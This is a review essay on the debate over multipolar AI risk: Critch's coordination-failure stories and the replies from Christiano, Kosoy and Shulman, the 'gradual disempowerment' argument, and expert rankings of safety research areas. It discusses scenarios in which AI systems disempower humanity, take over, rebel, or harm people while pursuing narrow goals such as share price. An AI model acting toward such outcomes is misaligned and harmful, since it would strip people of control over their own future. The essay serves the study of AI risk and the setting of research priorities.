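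Another reader challenged Christiano's assumption that companies serve their shareholders today. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company that the shareholder has invested in. An AI system that maximised the share price would keep doing both. This is a good reason to doubt that aligning AI with companies is enough to protect people. But Christiano was asking about systems aligned with the owners themselves, which would count the pollution as a harm.

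Kosoy also read the disasters as ordinary failures of individual alignment, but she looked for a version of Critch's argument that would survive this objection. She suggested that keeping a system aligned might reduce its performance. Competing systems that could not cooperate would then have to give up alignment or lose to competitors, and research on cooperation would prevent this by enabling them to agree to stay aligned. But she objected that people with aligned but uncooperative AI systems could ask them to design cooperative ones. The systems would also have a reason to change themselves, even if each saw only a small chance that the others would do the same. She therefore thought that solving alignment for one person and one system might largely solve cooperation too, though she wanted more research on the question.

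Critch's own work on programs that read each other's source code gives Kosoy's argument some support. His program cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too, so adopting that design carries little risk even if most opponents turn out to be hostile. But the proof requires access to the opponent's code, and companies and armies keep theirs secret. Her argument also requires aligned systems to become good at designing agreements before competition removes the people who would ask them to.

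Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of AI, argued that governments would intervene to prevent human extinction. A handful of powers controlled much of the world economy, and they had invaded small countries and regulated companies over far less serious matters. An honest, aligned AI adviser would tell their leaders that they were about to die along with everybody else. These powers were few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to bear the cost of slowing down. Shulman concluded that aligning individual AI systems reasonably well would remove most of the risk. He allowed that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that his argument would fail if tiny firms or countries could match the great powers before anyone stopped them.

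In reply to Shulman, Critch gave a probability of at least 10% to a scenario in which two or more cultures keep reducing their control over their own AI systems until humanity dies out against its will. He gave at most about 3% to a single power taking over the world. Both figures had fallen considerably over about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressuring the industry. If these were the only two dangers, the first would account for at least 77% of the total risk.

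This is broadly consistent with Critch's less precise replies that spring, in which he attributed a "plurality" of all existential failure and a "majority" of AI-driven extinction to dangers of this kind. Because these are shares of different totals, the difference in wording does not mean that his confidence changed.

Critch's 10% is also based on how many parties he expects to be involved in the disaster, not on how much of the risk would remain if each party's AI systems did what that party wanted. Shulman pointed out that the 10% might include a rebellion by misaligned software from several companies or countries, which better alignment would help to prevent.

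One commenter offered a fast story that needed no serious misalignment. Military leaders see their AI systems outperform people at many tasks and wrongly assume the systems are also good at strategy. The systems commit to immediate retaliation and sincerely advise the leaders that this is safe. A conflict then escalates before anyone can intervene. Shulman thought that systems capable enough to be given such authority would be able to forecast the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might not find out which abilities their systems lacked. This is the most convincing of the examples because it requires only ordinary overconfidence. However, better tests of what AI systems can do would help prevent it at least as much as research on cooperation.

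Shah concluded that the stories described much the same disaster as a story Christiano published soon afterwards. Critch presented it as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of alignment, and Shah thought that fixing either would make the disaster much less plausible. If the disaster requires both failures, halving the chance of either one halves the risk. The stories therefore don't show which research is more useful, because that depends on which chance researchers can reduce more easily. Shah's best guess was that alignment was the better choice for technical researchers, but he thought this mattered less than which subject a particular person found more interesting.

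### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, David Krueger (Critch's co-author on *ARCHES* in 2020) and colleagues gave the multipolar side a broader argument in *Gradual disempowerment* (2025). They argue that steady improvements in AI could end human influence over the world without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. Once machines are better workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions, these institutions will have less reason to look after people.

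The paper compares governments that live on taxes from automated companies to *rentier states*, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. A government that does not depend on its citizens' taxes can neglect their schools and ignore their protests. In Critch's stories, regulators are mostly too slow, but under these conditions they could also lose their reason to respond to people. This is also a problem for Christiano, who hoped to rely on improved versions of existing institutions, because those institutions may lose that reason just when people need them most.

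Critics replied much as they had in 2021. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that if each AI system served its user, people would ask the systems what would happen under different arrangements and reject any that left humans powerless. He thought the selfish desire of shareholders, board members and politicians to keep their power would be enough to keep some humans in charge, even without coordinating. These people could let AI systems run a company as long as they still decided how to spend its profits.

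Kulveit answered that this exaggerates how much control powerful people have today. In his view, prime ministers and chief executives largely serve the interests of the institutions they lead, and receive status and money in return. Even a wise AI adviser might be unable to help. It could tell a citizen that the government needed radical reform but refuse to explain how to achieve it, because government overseers would consider the advice illegal.

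Another defender of the paper proposed a model with two groups, each of which has an AI system that does what it asks. The first group asks for as much power as possible by the end of the week. The second asks for the same, on condition that its human members stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will be the first, but its people may no longer control it. The model's weak point is the assumption that only one group survives, which Greenblatt questioned. In the two-company example, the less careful company ended up 9% larger in one case and 2.4 times as large in the other. Either gap could be fatal in a war, but a smaller company or country can usually survive in peacetime.

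*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* agrees with the paper that AI could concentrate power in a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, but finds little reason to think that these people would lose power too if their AI systems were aligned. It argues that only a few countries and AI companies are likely to dominate and that a few dozen people control them. It doubts that people in that position would compete so fiercely that they all lost control.

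Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "alignment". Kulveit's side uses the word for systems that do roughly what their developers want and approve of. If it instead means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, then aligned AI would prevent disempowerment by definition. Critch and Christiano also understood the word differently in 2021, when one of them thought a company could gradually lose alignment and the other thought a system that lost it had never been properly aligned.

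People who believe the main danger is an AI takeover may still want to preserve people's influence, which would favour Critch's socially complex areas even for those who reject his account of how humanity might die out. Greenblatt and *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* both allow that most people could lose their influence while a few keep theirs, which is close to Kosoy's outcome B. One of the paper's authors also said in the comments that gradual disempowerment interested them partly because it makes a sudden AI takeover more likely. Shah noted in his summary of the essay that research on fairness might help prevent power from becoming centralised.

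### Other rankings

Few published rankings are comparable to Critch's. In 2022 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors rated research problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. Critch did not score tractability separately. Robustness is also more prominent in Hendrycks's work than in Critch's ranking. Hendrycks argues that a capable system trained to satisfy another network will find and exploit that network's mistakes, so the network judging it has to be robust. Critch's score of 1 for robustness reflects the needs of companies selling a reliable product, whereas Hendrycks's argument concerns whether people can supervise AI systems at all.

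The largest comparison comes from a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for their agreement with two statements:

- **Importance.** Solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage.
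- **Tractability.** An extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table pairs Critch's areas with their nearest equivalents, none of which match exactly.

| Critch's area and helpfulness score | Nearest areas in the survey, with their ranks |
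|---|---|
| Interpretability (8) | Validating and applying interpretability methods (13th), transparency (29th), explainability (40th), feature and circuit analysis (60th) |
| Accountability (8) | Too few ratings |
| Computational social choice (7) | Managing conflicts between values (10th), pluralistic value alignment (19th), mechanism design and multi-agent communication (64th) |
| Human–robot interaction (6) | Human–AI interaction and collaboration (57th) |
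| Fairness (6) | Too few ratings |
| Side-effect minimisation (4) | Robustness to underspecification (26th) |
| Agent foundations (3) | Decision theory (53rd), embedded agency (59th) |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (2) | Six areas of research on multi-agent interactions (7th, 8th, 11th, 16th, 17th and 18th) |
| Preference learning (1) | Better ways to elicit people's preferences (43rd), recursive reward modelling (63rd), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (69th) |
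| Out-of-distribution robustness (1) | Uncertainty quantification (35th), adversarial robustness (65th) |

Like Critch, the experts placed preference learning well below the top and ranked some work on conflicting values highly. They differed from him most over multi-agent research, which they ranked highly, but part of the difference comes from how the survey defined the subject. Critch scored a field that mostly trained groups of machines to perform well, whereas the survey covered detecting collusion, securing groups of agents and measuring how they behave. One of its examples of existing work is a 2022 paper that Critch wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. The high ranks therefore support his belief that interactions between AI systems are dangerous, without contradicting his low opinion of the field as it stood in 2020.

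The experts disagreed about interpretability. They rated research on how language models reason 5 out of 5 for importance, but only 3.5 for tractability. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to find the parts of a network that represent particular concepts, drew the second-most disagreement of any area. The raters preferred research that checks whether interpretability methods work. The survey closed before the largest interpretability teams moved away from trying to understand whole models, but the ratings already reflected some of the doubts behind that decision.

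The top five areas were forecasting new abilities as models grow, testing for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, testing for deception and related behaviour, monitoring AI agents, and testing for hacking skills. None is among Critch's ten areas, though testing and monitoring would help to hold companies accountable. The experts valued finding out what an AI system can do before it causes harm. But they were answering a different question from Critch's, since an accident that kills 101 people is severe by the survey's standard but far from an existential catastrophe. The two-year limit also counts against theoretical work, and may partly explain the low ranks for decision theory and embedded agency.

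The survey did not ask the experts to count harmful uses against an area. One still worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might help people build dangerous ones. Another comment was that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with tools for surveillance, so governments should not control them directly. Critch would have included both concerns in his helpfulness scores, and either could have changed the order.

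The exact ranks are unreliable because some rest on only a few ratings. Forecasting new abilities came first with three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Managing conflicts between values came 10th with four raters, and would have tied for 20th if one of them had scored it a point lower on each question. The experts also chose which subjects to rate, so different people judged different areas, and many may have judged their own. More than four-fifths of those who described their background worked mainly in computer science or machine learning, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left fairness and similar subjects underrepresented. The missing scores for fairness and accountability do not mean that the experts thought these areas unimportant.

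Broader efforts to set priorities are less useful for choosing between fields. In 2025 an international group of researchers published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which describes many lines of technical work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it does not try to rank them, and neither do the other large overviews of the field. Critch spoke only for himself, so he could say whose research matters least, which a group seeking many signatures has good reason to avoid.

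Other experts have ranked the dangers instead of the research. A study with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the *Delphi method*, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds to show where they agree and disagree. According to MIT Sloan, the experts judged five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm over the next five years: dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Competitive pressure and concentrated power are central to Critch's stories and to the argument over gradual disempowerment, so his concerns are no longer unusual among people who study AI risk.

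The experts were more hopeful about competitive pressure than about centralised power. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report that the experts gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm even if people took practical steps to reduce them. The five included centralised power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, but not competitive pressure. These results fit better with a future in which a few people gain control than with one in which competition destroys everyone.

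These estimates are hard to take literally, because the chance of each of the 24 risks in the study stayed above 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 71%. The risks presumably overlap a great deal, since someone who uses AI to seize power might also use it to spread false information. The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

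The experts' concern about concentrated power is not reflected in the scores from the survey of research areas. O'Brien and colleagues included methods for limiting the concentration of power in their accountability category, but too few of the 53 experts rated them to produce a score.
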